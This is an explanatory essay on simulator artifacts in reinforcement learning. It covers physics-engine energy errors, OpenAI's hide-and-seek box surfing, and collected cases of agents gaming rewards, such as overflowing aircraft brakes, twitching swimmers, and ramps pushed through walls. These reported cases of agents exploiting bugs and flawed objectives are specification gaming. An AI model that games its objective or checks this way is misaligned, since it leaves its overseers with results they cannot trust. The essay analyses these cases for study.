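# Simulator bugs mistaken for discoveries of causal structure

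## What a simulator artifact is, and when it becomes a false discovery

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Trial and error on real machines is slow and tends to break them, so researchers mostly train agents in a simulator, which is software that computes what happens next in an environment. Programmers write some simulators by hand, as a physics engine (the part that moves and collides bodies) plus the rules of a game or task. Others are neural networks that have learned from recordings to predict what comes next. The real system that a simulator represents is called its target system.

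A simulator artifact is an effect that holds in a simulator but not in the target system. No simulator matches its target exactly, and agents sometimes find an action with a large, reliable effect that exists only because of the mismatch. The best-known case is box surfing, which agents learned in a hide-and-seek game at OpenAI. An artifact is a nuisance or a joke when agents are rewarded for winning, but it counts as a discovery when they are rewarded for surprise, control or finding causes. There are many documented cases of agents exploiting simulators, but much less evidence that rewards for surprise or control make them do it, and the two claims are often confused.

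### How a physics engine makes energy from nothing

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every body. From the forces acting at time t it works out accelerations, then moves the whole scene forward to time t + h, where h is the time step, often a sixtieth of a second in games. The chapter MuJoCo's *Computation*, part of the documentation of the engine underneath the hide-and-seek game, gives the standard recipe:

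v(t+h) = v(t) + h · a(t)

q(t+h) = q(t) + h · v(t+h)

Here a is acceleration, v is velocity and q is position. The method treats acceleration as constant for the whole step, which is exact only in the limit as h approaches zero. If h is too large, the simulation becomes unstable, and if it is too small, the simulation takes more computing time with no real gain in accuracy. Errors can also accumulate in one direction. For example, according to MuJoCo, a fast-spinning body with an uneven distribution of mass can gain energy when an engine handles gyroscopic forces in the simplest way. MuJoCo now includes a correction for this.

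Contacts are harder. A box falling at 3 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a sixtieth of a second, so it may be 1 centimetre above the floor at one instant and 4 centimetres inside it at the next. The engine first has to notice this: it measures the distance between the two surfaces, which comes out negative when they overlap. It then computes an impulse, a sudden change of momentum, large enough to stop the bodies from approaching each other. That leaves the box at rest inside the floor, so many engines enlarge the impulse a little to push the bodies apart, a trick known as Baumgarte stabilization. Box2D (2024), the site of an open-source engine for two-dimensional games, gives it in one line:

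impulse = −m · (v + 0.2 · s / h)

Here m is the effective mass, v is the speed at which the surfaces separate, and s is the gap between them, which is negative when they overlap. The 0.2 is an arbitrary tuning factor. If it were 1, the engine would try to remove the entire overlap in a single step.

If a one-kilogram box sits motionless 5 centimetres deep in the floor and h is a sixtieth of a second, the formula gives an impulse of 0.2 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.6, so the box leaves the step moving upwards at 0.6 metres per second. It gains 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, and nothing else in the scene loses any. Halving the time step doubles the speed for the same overlap. In the physical world, forcing the box into the floor would take work, and the push outwards would only return that work. In the simulator, the box got there without any work being done, because the engine does not check for collisions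 between time steps. The contact does not remove the extra energy afterwards. Havok (2026), a maker of commercial physics software, notes in describing its own solver that contacts push bodies apart but never pull.

Engine programmers know about this problem. Box2D describes the correction as crude but light on computation, and lists energy creation among the complaints against it. One alternative repairs the positions in a separate pass, using pseudo-velocities that never enter the real ones, so that objects that start out overlapping separate gently. This can still add a little potential energy, because the objects have to move. Another alternative solves the contacts a second time without the correction, which removes the extra speed but takes more computation. MuJoCo instead makes contacts soft on purpose, on the grounds that real materials deform too. Its documentation presents both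 soft and hard contact models as approximations to physical reality, each with its own weaknesses. So even a careful researcher had no error-free contact model to choose.

Such errors can have large effects when a search rewards behavior that exploits them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by copying and mutating the best scorers. In one account, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using a coarser time step for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. With the coarse step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision, and the corrective force pushed them back out, so the creatures vibrated quickly across the floor. The flaw had presumably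 been in the software all along, but it became a gait because the search rewarded fast movement. Cheney's team added damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set the time step.

### Inside the simulator, the bug is a real cause

Whether those creatures discovered that sinking into the ground causes forward motion depends on what causation is. Storms follow falling barometer readings, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. A long tradition in philosophy builds on this difference and regards causes, in the phrasing of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, as handles for manipulating effects.

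The modern version is the interventionist account, on which X causes Y if changing X by an intervention would change Y. An intervention sets a variable from outside, and setting X to the value x is usually written do(X = x). *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for an ideal intervention: nothing inside the system causes it, it acts directly on X, and it does not affect Y except through X. A person who pushes a barometer's needle only when the sky darkens violates the first condition and will wrongly conclude that the needle affects the weather.

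Simulators make these conditions unusually easy to meet. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software whose interactions have no real-world consequences. A researcher can therefore do things that no laboratory allows, such as resetting it to a chosen state and trying several actions from there. For example, if a simulated crate shoots into the air whenever the agent presses it into a corner, the researcher can restore the same state a thousand times and have the agent press in half the runs. If the crate flies in every run with the press and in none without it, this well-controlled experiment shows that pressing causes the flight, even though the flight comes from a bug.

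On the interventionist account, a simulator bug can be a cause. Yiu and colleagues stress that a causal relation counts as one whatever mechanism lies behind it, and they include relations that people have built. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car move, although no such relation existed before engineers created it. By the same reasoning, a programmer who writes a faulty contact rule adds a causal relation to the simulated world, and an agent that learns this relation has learned something true about that world.

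The mistake comes one step later, when somebody assumes that the relation also holds in the target system. In the notation of *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), T_s(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the simulator moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and T_r is the same probability in the real system. The engineer wants T_s to be close to T_r everywhere, but the agent only samples T_s. Another thousand runs with the crate would give a more precise estimate of T_s, but they are evidence about T_r only to the extent that the two match for that corner and that press. A false discovery is therefore a causal claim that is true of the simulator but has been applied to the target system. It remains valid as a claim about the software. Lehman and colleagues call such findings "unintended debugging", and Cheney's team used theirs to fix the simulator.

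A simulator artifact is an effect that appears in the simulator but disappears in the target system. A real effect simulated at the wrong size is usually not an artifact. If the simulated floor has a tenth too little friction, for example, a pushed box slides too far, but pushing moves boxes in both systems. Some cases are borderline, because the simulator inflates a real effect so much that a behaviour built on it fails in the target system.

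### It matters what the simulator is for

A false discovery needs a target system, and researchers do not always say whether they have one. Vandergrift and colleagues criticise this and separate two uses of simulators that papers tend to blur. In the first, the aim is to solve the simulator by finding the best possible behaviour in that particular software. Researchers can then fairly use parallel copies and resets, and the natural measure is the best behaviour found. In the second, the simulator is a proxy for learning in deployment, where the agent has a single environment that nobody can copy or rewind and every reward along the way counts. An algorithm that excels by the first standard can do poorly by the second. When they cut PQN, an algorithm designed to learn from many copies at once, from 128 copies of a small video game to one, it learned much more slowly.

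They set aside a third use, sim-to-real transfer, in which an engineer trains a behaviour in a faithful simulator and then runs it on the real machine. Excluding it as out of scope is reasonable for their argument, but artifacts matter most in this case because the behaviour itself has to work on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a behaviour can do very well in simulation merely by exploiting modelling inaccuracies, and that running it on hardware can endanger the robot and anyone nearby.

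The other two uses carry less risk, but still some. When a simulator is a proxy, the lesson about the learning algorithm has to carry over. An agent that launches crates may still show which of two algorithms learns faster, but it may show only which one finds the bug first. When the goal is to solve the simulator, there may be no target at all. A video game studied for its own sake has none, so nothing in it can be an artifact. But Vandergrift and colleagues also put under this heading an engineer who simulates a wastewater plant that has not yet been built, to find the best controller and so assess the design. Here the planned plant is the target, and if the controller relies on an error in the simulated pumps, the assessment of the design will be wrong.

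### Four ways to get behaviour nobody intended

The crate in the corner is an example of numerical error in the engine. The programmers meant to model solid bodies, but the simulated bodies did not behave as solid because of errors in the arithmetic.

A rule of the environment can also permit something physically impossible even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a simulated motorboat's propeller might give thrust whether or not it is in the water, so an agent that has to reach the far side of a peninsula drives up the beach and across the fields. The physics engine computes the boat's motion correctly from the forces it receives, but the designers forgot to make thrust depend on water. Box surfing is another example, going by its environment's designers' explanation, although people usually describe it as a bug in the physics.

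A learned simulator's predictions are worst in situations unlike its training recordings, and an agent trained inside it tends to end up in those situations. Suppose a neural network has learned to imitate a kitchen from recordings in which the cook never looked away from a boiling pot. The recordings don't show what happens when the camera turns to the wall, and the network wrongly predicts that the pot goes cold. An agent trained in this simulator to stop pots from boiling over learns to stare at the wall. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a real case from the game Doom, where an agent trained inside such a network learned to move so that enemy fireballs fizzled out.

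The last source is a flawed reward in a correct simulator. A simulated harvester earns a point each time an apple passes the barn door, so it carries one apple in and out repeatedly. A real harvester with the same reward could do the same, so the behaviour is not a simulator artifact. Specification gaming, the wider term for satisfying a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, covers both this behaviour and the use of simulator artifacts to earn reward.

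Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish flawed objectives that agents exploit within the intended mechanics from weaknesses of the environment. But how they classify a case depends partly on how it was fixed. In one case, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II ran outside the area that the training software controlled, where the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so they classed the case as an environmental weakness. They say they would have classed it as a flawed reward if they had added a penalty instead. Whether the effect would hold in the target system does not depend on the fix, but applying that test requires someone to name a target.

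### What the agent is paid for

A task reward scores an agent on an outcome the designer wants, such as winning or moving forward. A bug increases the reward only as much as it helps the agent achieve that outcome, however spectacular the bug is.

Intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's own experience, not on the task. The agent gets a novelty reward for reaching states or trying behaviours that are new to it. It gets a prediction-error reward when its internal model fails to predict what happens, which is the nearest thing to a reward for surprise. It gets a control reward when its choice of action reliably affects what it observes next. The standard control reward is empowerment, which Yiu and colleagues describe as a reward for actions that are varied and that predict their outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are valuable. Some researchers directly reward an agent for finding out which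 factors in its environment change the result.

These rewards can fail even without an artifact. Dharna and colleagues describe how Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* with a reward for screens it had not seen before. The agent left the starting room, reached a spot in the first town with rippling water, animated flowers and people walking about, and stayed there because the picture kept changing. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. The animation is part of the game, so the agent had not found an error in the simulator. This is known as the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent gets stuck watching static or other meaningless change.

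A control reward gives little for flowers, since they sway the same way whatever the agent does. But the crate in the corner reliably flies when the agent presses and stays put otherwise, so it can keep earning reward for as long as the bug remains.

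## The hide-and-seek experiment and box surfing

Box surfing, unlike the flying crate, is a real example. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at the AI company OpenAI had two groups of agents play hide-and-seek in an arena built on MuJoCo to see how far competition alone could push the agents to learn new skills. When one side finds a better strategy, the other side faces a harder problem, and its solution makes the game harder for the first side again. The researchers call this self-made sequence of lessons an autocurriculum.

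### The game and its rewards

Each team has one to three agents. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms that the software generates anew for each game. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or move the boxes and ramps. An agent sees only what is in front of it and not blocked from view.

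At every step, an agent can move by turning and applying a force to itself along the floor. It can also grab the nearest object and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. In the physics engine, each agent is a ball that cannot jump.

Once the seekers are free, every hider gets +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, so over the remaining 144 steps a seeker can earn anything from −144 to +144. An agent that strays too far outside the play area gets −10. Agents get no other reward, and OpenAI stresses in its post about the project that they had no direct incentive to touch objects or explore.

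The seekers earned a task reward for seeing hiders and nothing for surprise, control or finding out how boxes behave. A seeker that rode a box across the arena got no reward for the ride itself, only for any hiders it saw along the way or at the end.

### Six stages, with a long wait before the fifth

The agents began by acting randomly and learned by playing against each other. Baker and colleagues identified six stages, each of which pressured the other team to change its play.

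| Stage | Games played by then | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock them |
| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the forts and climb in |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the forts |
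| 6 | About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), which also puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

The researchers first thought stage four was the last. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and the seekers could no longer move the ramps but could still climb them. After another 270 million games, the seekers had learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. From the top of the box, they could also see over walls. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this and found it exciting.

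The rule that makes surfing possible had been in the environment since the first game. But while the seekers could move ramps, they had an easier way into the forts and little reason to ride a box. Surfing became useful only after the hiders stopped them from moving the ramps. A researcher who had ended the experiment at 110 million games, when the strategies seemed to have settled, would have seen no sign of the flaw in the software.

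The amount of computing also mattered. OpenAI varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience used in each update of the agents. With the two smallest batches, the agents never reached stage four in the games allotted to them. A laboratory with a smaller budget could easily have published results on the forts and ramps without ever seeing box surfing.

### How a seeker rides a box

Baker and colleagues briefly explain that agents can surf because the movement action lets them apply a force to themselves whether or not they are on the ground. If an agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. Working through the forces shows exactly which piece of physics is missing.

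A person walks by pushing backwards on the floor, and the floor pushes the person forwards with an equal force F. The agents have no feet, so the programmers applied F to the agent directly and left out the backward push. This is harmless when the agent is on the floor, because the floor would not have moved anyway.

On top of a box the omission matters. A person who stands on a box and tries to walk forwards pushes the box backwards with a force of −F. If the person also holds on to the box, so that the two move as one body, the forces cancel:

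F − F = 0

The person and the box stay where they are. In the simulator nothing applies −F to the box. Once F is larger than the friction f between the box and the floor, the pair accelerates at

a = (F − f) / (m_agent + m_box)

where the two m's are the masses of the agent and the box. The rider behaves as if it had a small jet engine on its back.

When an agent grabs, the environment attaches it to the nearest box within reach and keeps their relative position fixed until the agent lets go. The only condition is distance, so an agent can grab the box it is standing on. Without this attachment, a seeker that pushed itself forwards would tend to slide off the edge. The hiders' defence in stage six works because a locked box stays in place regardless of the force on its rider.

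Box surfing loosely resembles something people can do in reality. Someone standing on a crate can shuffle it along by lurching, because friction holds the crate in place during the gentle part of the movement but lets it slip during the sharp part. But each jerk moves the crate only a few centimetres, and a steady glide across a room requires something outside the crate to push against.

### An error in the rules, not in the arithmetic

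Box surfing has the same source, among the four sources of unintended behaviour, as the motorboat whose propeller works on dry land. MuJoCo correctly computed the motion produced by a force on the agent and a weld between two bodies. The mistake was in the movement rule, which should have made the force depend on what the agent was standing on. A shorter time step would not fix this, since the seeker could still apply the same force at every step.

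Many accounts describe surfing differently, partly because of OpenAI. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the company announced on Twitter that the agents ended up using tools to "break our simulated physics". Dharna and colleagues say surfing exploits a bug in the physics simulator, although a few lines later they quote OpenAI's explanation that it results from the way agents move. Baker and colleagues themselves list surfing among small inaccuracies in the design of the environment, and list inaccuracies in the simulated physics separately.

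An engineer who blamed MuJoCo for box surfing might switch to a more accurate physics engine, but the seekers would still surf if the new environment kept the same movement rule. The fix is to let agents push themselves only when they touch the ground, or to apply the opposite force to whatever they are standing on.

Baker and colleagues hoped for skills relevant to humans, and OpenAI presents the environment as a high-fidelity physics simulator. So although the arena was not built to represent any particular machine or place, its implied target is the ordinary physical world, with agents that walk or roll. Surfing fails in that world, so it is a simulator artifact. The movement rule would be roughly right if the target were a small drone that gripped a crate and flew forwards, because a drone pushes against the air and not against the crate.

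Some readers assumed that surfing applied to the physical world. Quanta Magazine presented it as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, and reported that the researchers saw such behaviours as proof that their system could discover the unexpected in a setting with real-world rules. That description of the setting is wrong for surfing, which depends on a rule that the real world does not have. The wider claim about competition is better supported, because competition did lead the agents to strategies that nobody had programmed, and forts and ramps also work in the real world.

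### Ramps through walls, and hiders who ran away

OpenAI published captions for four surprising behaviours, including surfing, and Packt Hub, a site for software developers, republished the captions. The other three behaviours also arose under the reward for seeing or staying hidden, but they have different causes.

One is a true error in how the engine simulates contacts, which hiders learned to exploit to get rid of ramps. Dharna and colleagues describe a hider pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall to where no seeker could reach it. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* (2019) gives the same account. Quanta Magazine, by contrast, reported that the simulator ruled out impossibilities such as agents walking through walls.

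The published descriptions do not cover the mechanics, but MuJoCo's soft contacts may explain the behaviour. The force that separates two overlapping bodies grows as they sink into each other, but a hard enough push can still drive a ramp deep into a thin wall. Once the ramp is past the middle of the wall, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the contact force pushes it outwards. In a corner, two walls act on the ramp at once, which could be why the angle mattered. Even if this explanation is wrong, the behaviour is an artifact in any simulation meant to represent a physical system, because solid ramps do not pass through solid walls.

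The seekers could also launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This trick is harder to classify because a fast body does leave the top of a ramp in the real world. The caption gives no cause for the launch, which may be a real effect, a real effect at the wrong size, or a push from the contact solver like the one that lifted the sunken box in the first section.

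In early versions, the arena had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders used their head start to grab a wall, then backed away from the seekers for the rest of the game, holding the wall up as a screen, and that this strategy always won. OpenAI's caption, as reproduced by Packt Hub, describes hiders running away with a box, and only in rare cases. The designers responded by adding walls around the play area and the penalty of 10 for leaving it.

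This strategy is physically realistic. A child with a sheet of plywood and an endless field could do the same, and would be just as hard to find. The designers had not set a boundary for the play area, an omission they might also have made in a real game, so the behaviour is specification gaming rather than a simulator artifact.

People often tell these stories together as agents "breaking physics". Only the ramps in the corner clearly fit that description.

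### What novelty rewards did in the same arena

The hide-and-seek arena contained at least two artifacts, so it was a good place to test whether rewards for surprise or novelty make agents more likely to find them. Baker and colleagues did train agents there on novelty rewards, but they wanted to show that competition produces more meaningful behaviour than curiosity does.

Their main comparison used count-based exploration, which keeps a tally of how often the agent has visited each state and pays more for rare ones. In the usual version, the reward shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. The designer has to decide what counts as a state. Baker and colleagues tried three versions:

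- the position of the boxes on the floor, with one agent
- the position, rotation and velocity of the boxes, with one agent
- everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, with one to three agents

They also tried random network distillation, a method meant for complicated observations. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict that list. The reward is the second network's prediction error, which is larger for unfamiliar observations. This is still a novelty reward, because the second network does not predict what will happen next.

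In these runs, agents and objects started in one quarter of the arena so that there were new areas to explore. The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved during a game as a rough proxy for meaningful interaction. When the state included only the boxes' floor positions, agents moved around a great deal and shifted boxes consistently. Movement fell with each richer description of the state, and box movement fell most. Random network distillation did slightly better than count-based exploration when both used the full observations.

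The number of possible states helps to explain the fall. If the software divides each quantity into ten ranges, the position of one box on the floor has 10² = 100 possible values, and an agent must push the box somewhere else to reach a new one. Adding one number for rotation and three for velocity raises the total to 10⁶, or a million, so the agent can reach new states by jostling the box where it stands. OpenAI describes the novelty-seeking agents as moving objects around without apparent direction. Baker and colleagues conclude that in complex environments someone would have to pick out the interesting quantities by hand, which competition does not require.

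Baker and colleagues report no exploit by any of these agents. All the exploits recorded in the arena came from agents that were trying to win. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the claim that curiosity is what leads agents to simulator bugs, because the comparison was not designed to find exploits. A seeker surfing on a box and one pushing a box along the floor both show up as movement of an agent and a box, so somebody would have had to watch the recordings specifically for surfing.

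The novelty rewards also gave agents little reason to surf. Counting box positions gives the same reward whether an agent pushes a box to a new corner or rides it there, and pushing is far easier to learn. The competing seekers had a reason to learn the harder method because the hiders had blocked the other routes, an obstacle the novelty-seeking agents didn't face. No agent in the study was trained with a reward for errors in predicting what happens next, or with a control reward, so the results don't apply to those.

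### Five tests in the same physics

Baker and colleagues also wanted to measure what the hide-and-seek agents had learned. They designed five tests and gave each to three kinds of agent: one that had first played hide-and-seek, one first trained on count-based exploration, and one that started from scratch. All three could then train on the test itself, so the comparison measured whether the earlier experience helped.

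Three of the tests concern memory and navigation. In Object Counting, an agent fixed in place watches six boxes slide behind a wall to the left or right and has to report how many went each way. For this test, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small added part to read the answer from its memory. In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box among several rooms, lock it and return to where it started. In Sequential Lock, it has to lock several boxes in an order it isn't told, and it needs ramps to move between rooms because they have no doors.

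The other two tasks involve handling objects. In Construction from Blueprint, the agent has to put a box on each of one to four marked spots. In Shelter Construction, it has to surround a cylinder with boxes, which is close to what hiders do in every game.

The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished with higher scores than both other kinds on three of the five tests, though the advantage was modest. OpenAI points out that the agents could move boxes precisely enough to build a shelter in the game, yet could not use this skill elsewhere after a little extra training. The researchers suspect that the agents store their skills in a tangled form that is hard to adapt. They also tested agents from each stage of training and found that performance on the two handling tests was unrelated to how far the agents had progressed, so learning to surf did not make them generally better with boxes.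 Igor Mordatch, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour looked humanlike but that it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge as people do.

These transfer tests gave the agents new tasks, but they could not have exposed surfing as an artifact. They used the same engine, kinds of objects and actions as the game, including the force that moves an agent even when it has nothing to push against. In a test with ramps and boxes, an agent that surfed to its goal would have scored well. Even a poor score would not have pointed to the movement rule, because an agent can fail a new task for many reasons unrelated to physics. To expose the artifact, somebody would have had to change that rule and check whether the seekers still crossed the arena.

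Random layouts did not prevent box surfing either, because the faulty force followed the same rule in every arena and seekers could rely on it. Each game had different rooms, numbers of boxes and starting positions, which stopped agents from memorising one arena. When Baker and colleagues reduced this randomness, the agents passed through fewer stages. In one pared-down version, the hiders ended up running away with boxes as movable shields. More varied layouts therefore went together with more inventive play, including surfing.

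*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a set of simulated worlds for agents built on large pretrained models. The agents see each world through images from a neural network, and after each round they write what they learned in a playbook for the next. In the hide-and-seek world, they built shelters and used ramps within a handful of games. This is some evidence that forts and ramps do not depend on a quirk of OpenAI's 2019 arena. But these agents did not have to discover what a ramp is for, because their models had already learned this in pretraining, so their speed is little evidence of what trial and error alone would find.

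## Reported simulator exploits, sorted by what the agent was rewarded for

Researchers have published dozens of other reports of agents exploiting software flaws, and three collections include many of the best-known ones. In these reports, the agents that exploited clear physics-engine errors were rewarded for performing a task. Agents rewarded for novelty or variety also behaved strangely, but mostly in ways that would be possible in the real world.

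### Where the stories come from

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution researchers' mailing lists. They received 90, published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the people whose stories they chose co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, although some describe work done more than twenty years earlier. Until then, researchers had mostly shared such stories at conferences, because they rarely mentioned bugs in papers once the bugs were fixed.

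Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, introduced her own list in a 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several earlier lists and added a form through which anyone can submit a case. She wanted clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, most with a link to the original source. These sources include journal articles, YouTube videos, a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and a comment on the forum Hacker News. According to the entry about a reappearing key in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the supposed flaw may be an intended feature.

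Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 stories from evolution, reinforcement learning, language models and automated science. Sixteen are new and come from the scientists involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts, and for some of these the team asked the original researchers for more detail. The team mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave.

The collections are not independent. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the copied list credit Lehman and colleagues, and both Lehman and Krakovna helped write the newest collection, so a story that appears in all three may still come from one person's account.

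The collections also can't show how often agents exploit simulators, because nobody has counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The figure of 32 stories out of 90 is only the share of submissions that the editors chose. Striking cases are also more likely to reach a collection. Researchers will write up a creature that shoots into the air, but when a robot slides slightly too far, they usually just correct the friction setting. The collections do establish that many kinds of agent have exploited many kinds of software.

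### Agents with a task to do

The table sorts cases that involve simulated bodies or materials. The last column is a judgement based on the published descriptions, most of which report no trial on a physical machine.

| Behaviour | Rewarded for | Source of the fault | Possible in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brakes demand so much force that the simulator records none | Stopping planes gently | Numerical error | No |
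| Swimmers twitch to gain speed | Swimming | Numerical error | No |
| Jumpers knock their own corners together and fly upwards | Jumping | Collision handling | No |
| A running figure spins wildly | Forward speed | Numerical error | No |
| A walker hooks its legs together and slides | Walking | Collision handling | No |
| Game robots wiggle up vertical walls | Getting around in the game | Engine bug of unknown kind | No |
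| Carbon atoms all occupy one point | Low energy | Missing rule in the energy model | No |
| Tall creatures fall over | Average speed | Flawed reward | Yes |
| An arm with a dead motor swings itself round | Reaching a target | Motor disabled by mistake | Yes |
| A humanoid slides on its hips | Variety of gaits | Height limit removed on purpose | Probably |
| A six-legged robot walks on its elbows | Speed, for each pattern of foot contact | None evident | Probably |
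| An arm forces its locked gripper open | Variety of box positions | Unclear | Perhaps |

The aircraft case comes from Robert Feldt's 1998 paper, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*. Feldt was evolving software for the brakes that stop planes on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how much pressure to put on the drums. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs called for a force so large that the number could not be stored and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. The exact mechanism is a little unclear, because Lehman and colleagues' heading for the story attributes the error to floating-point numbers, which on most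 computers overflow to infinity, not zero.

The twitching swimmers come from Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures, whose bodies and control systems evolved together. Sims's simulator used the simple Euler method, which differs from MuJoCo's recipe in one detail: it moves each body using the old velocity instead of the new one. The effect is easy to calculate for a limb that swings like a weight on a spring. If h is the time step and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second, each step changes the limb's energy E as follows:

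E(t+h) = (1 + h²ω²) · E(t)

The creatures that Sims bred for swimming twitched small body parts and reached impossible speeds. Without resistance, a swinging limb's energy should stay constant, but in the simulation it grows at every step, and the error increases with the square of the limb's frequency. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains 0.4 percent more energy per step, while one that twitches ten times a second gains 39 percent. Resistance from the simulated water could easily hide the smaller error, which may be why the integration method worked well for ordinary motion.

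Numerical overflow appears again in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021). According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent was meant to make Half Cheetah, a standard running figure in MuJoCo, go forwards as fast as possible, but it spun the figure until the numbers overflowed. The wall-climbing robots come from NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play, and the list traces them to a 2005 paper by Stanley and colleagues. Players put up walls so that their robots would learn to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, using a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.

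No earlier paper reports the carbon case. William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between atoms, and the search put all the atoms in the same place. They corrected the formula and tried again, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their formula had presumably worked well for arrangements that a physicist would think of trying, but the search was not limited to those.

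Some task-driven agents exploited the reward with physically possible behavior. Sims first scored his land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, sometimes with a somersault to carry them further. A real falling tree also moves fast for a moment, so the fault was in the reward. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

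A simulator bug doesn't always produce an artifact. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when a change to the simulator made the search take five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn towards distant targets. The evolved controllers moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little each time, much as a person can turn themselves on a swivel chair. This motion follows ordinary mechanics, even though the controllers needed it only because of a software error.

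In several of these cases, the researchers suspected a problem from the score because they had a rough idea of what a sensible result would look like. Feldt's programs scored too well too soon, and the arm took far too long. In a later project on jumping creatures, Peter Krcah saw scores rise nearly tenfold, then watched the creatures and found them somersaulting on the end of a long pole.

### Agents looking for novelty or variety

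Peter Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent, which stopped to watch the flowers, is the clearest case of a pure novelty reward going wrong. His program shrank each screen image and compared it with earlier ones it had stored. If none was close enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new image.

A few small animations can occupy such a system for a long time, even when the game is working properly, as it was here. If the water, the flowers and two passers-by could each appear in ten ways, one spot would produce 10,000 different pictures. Raising the threshold worked because these pictures differ only slightly from one another, whereas a new street changes most of the screen. Dharna and colleagues also point out that the trap depended on the agent seeing raw pixels, and that an agent told only that flowers were present would have avoided it.

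The humanoid that slid on its hips is harder to interpret. Sumeet Batra and colleagues (2024) were testing PPGA, an algorithm that collects many different ways of moving instead of perfecting one. It describes each gait by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The team assumed that a walking robot could not score 0 on both feet.

Simulations of this kind usually stop when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps the robot's thrashing on the ground from obscuring what it did well before it fell. It also rules out any gait low to the ground. Batra's team removed the limit to see what would happen, and the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air, its feet almost never touching the floor.

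Dharna and colleagues describe this case inconsistently. They first say the agent exploited bugs in a hand-written physics engine, then later say it explored unusual gaits once the usual reset was removed. Their account supports only the second description. People can also shuffle along on their backsides, and nothing in the account requires energy from nowhere or bodies that pass through each other. The simulated floor might have been too slippery, but checking that would require measuring the friction or trying the gait on a physical robot.

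The reward for variety probably contributed. An agent rewarded only for speed might have gained nothing by keeping its feet off the floor, whereas PPGA was searching for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact. But Batra's team also removed a limit at the same time, and the account includes no comparison with an agent rewarded only for speed and trained without that limit. It therefore doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from the reward and how much from the missing limit.

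An older experiment had a similar result without a change of rules. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they built a collection of gaits in simulation. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, looked for the fastest gait for each combination of foot contacts. They expected it to find no gait for the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

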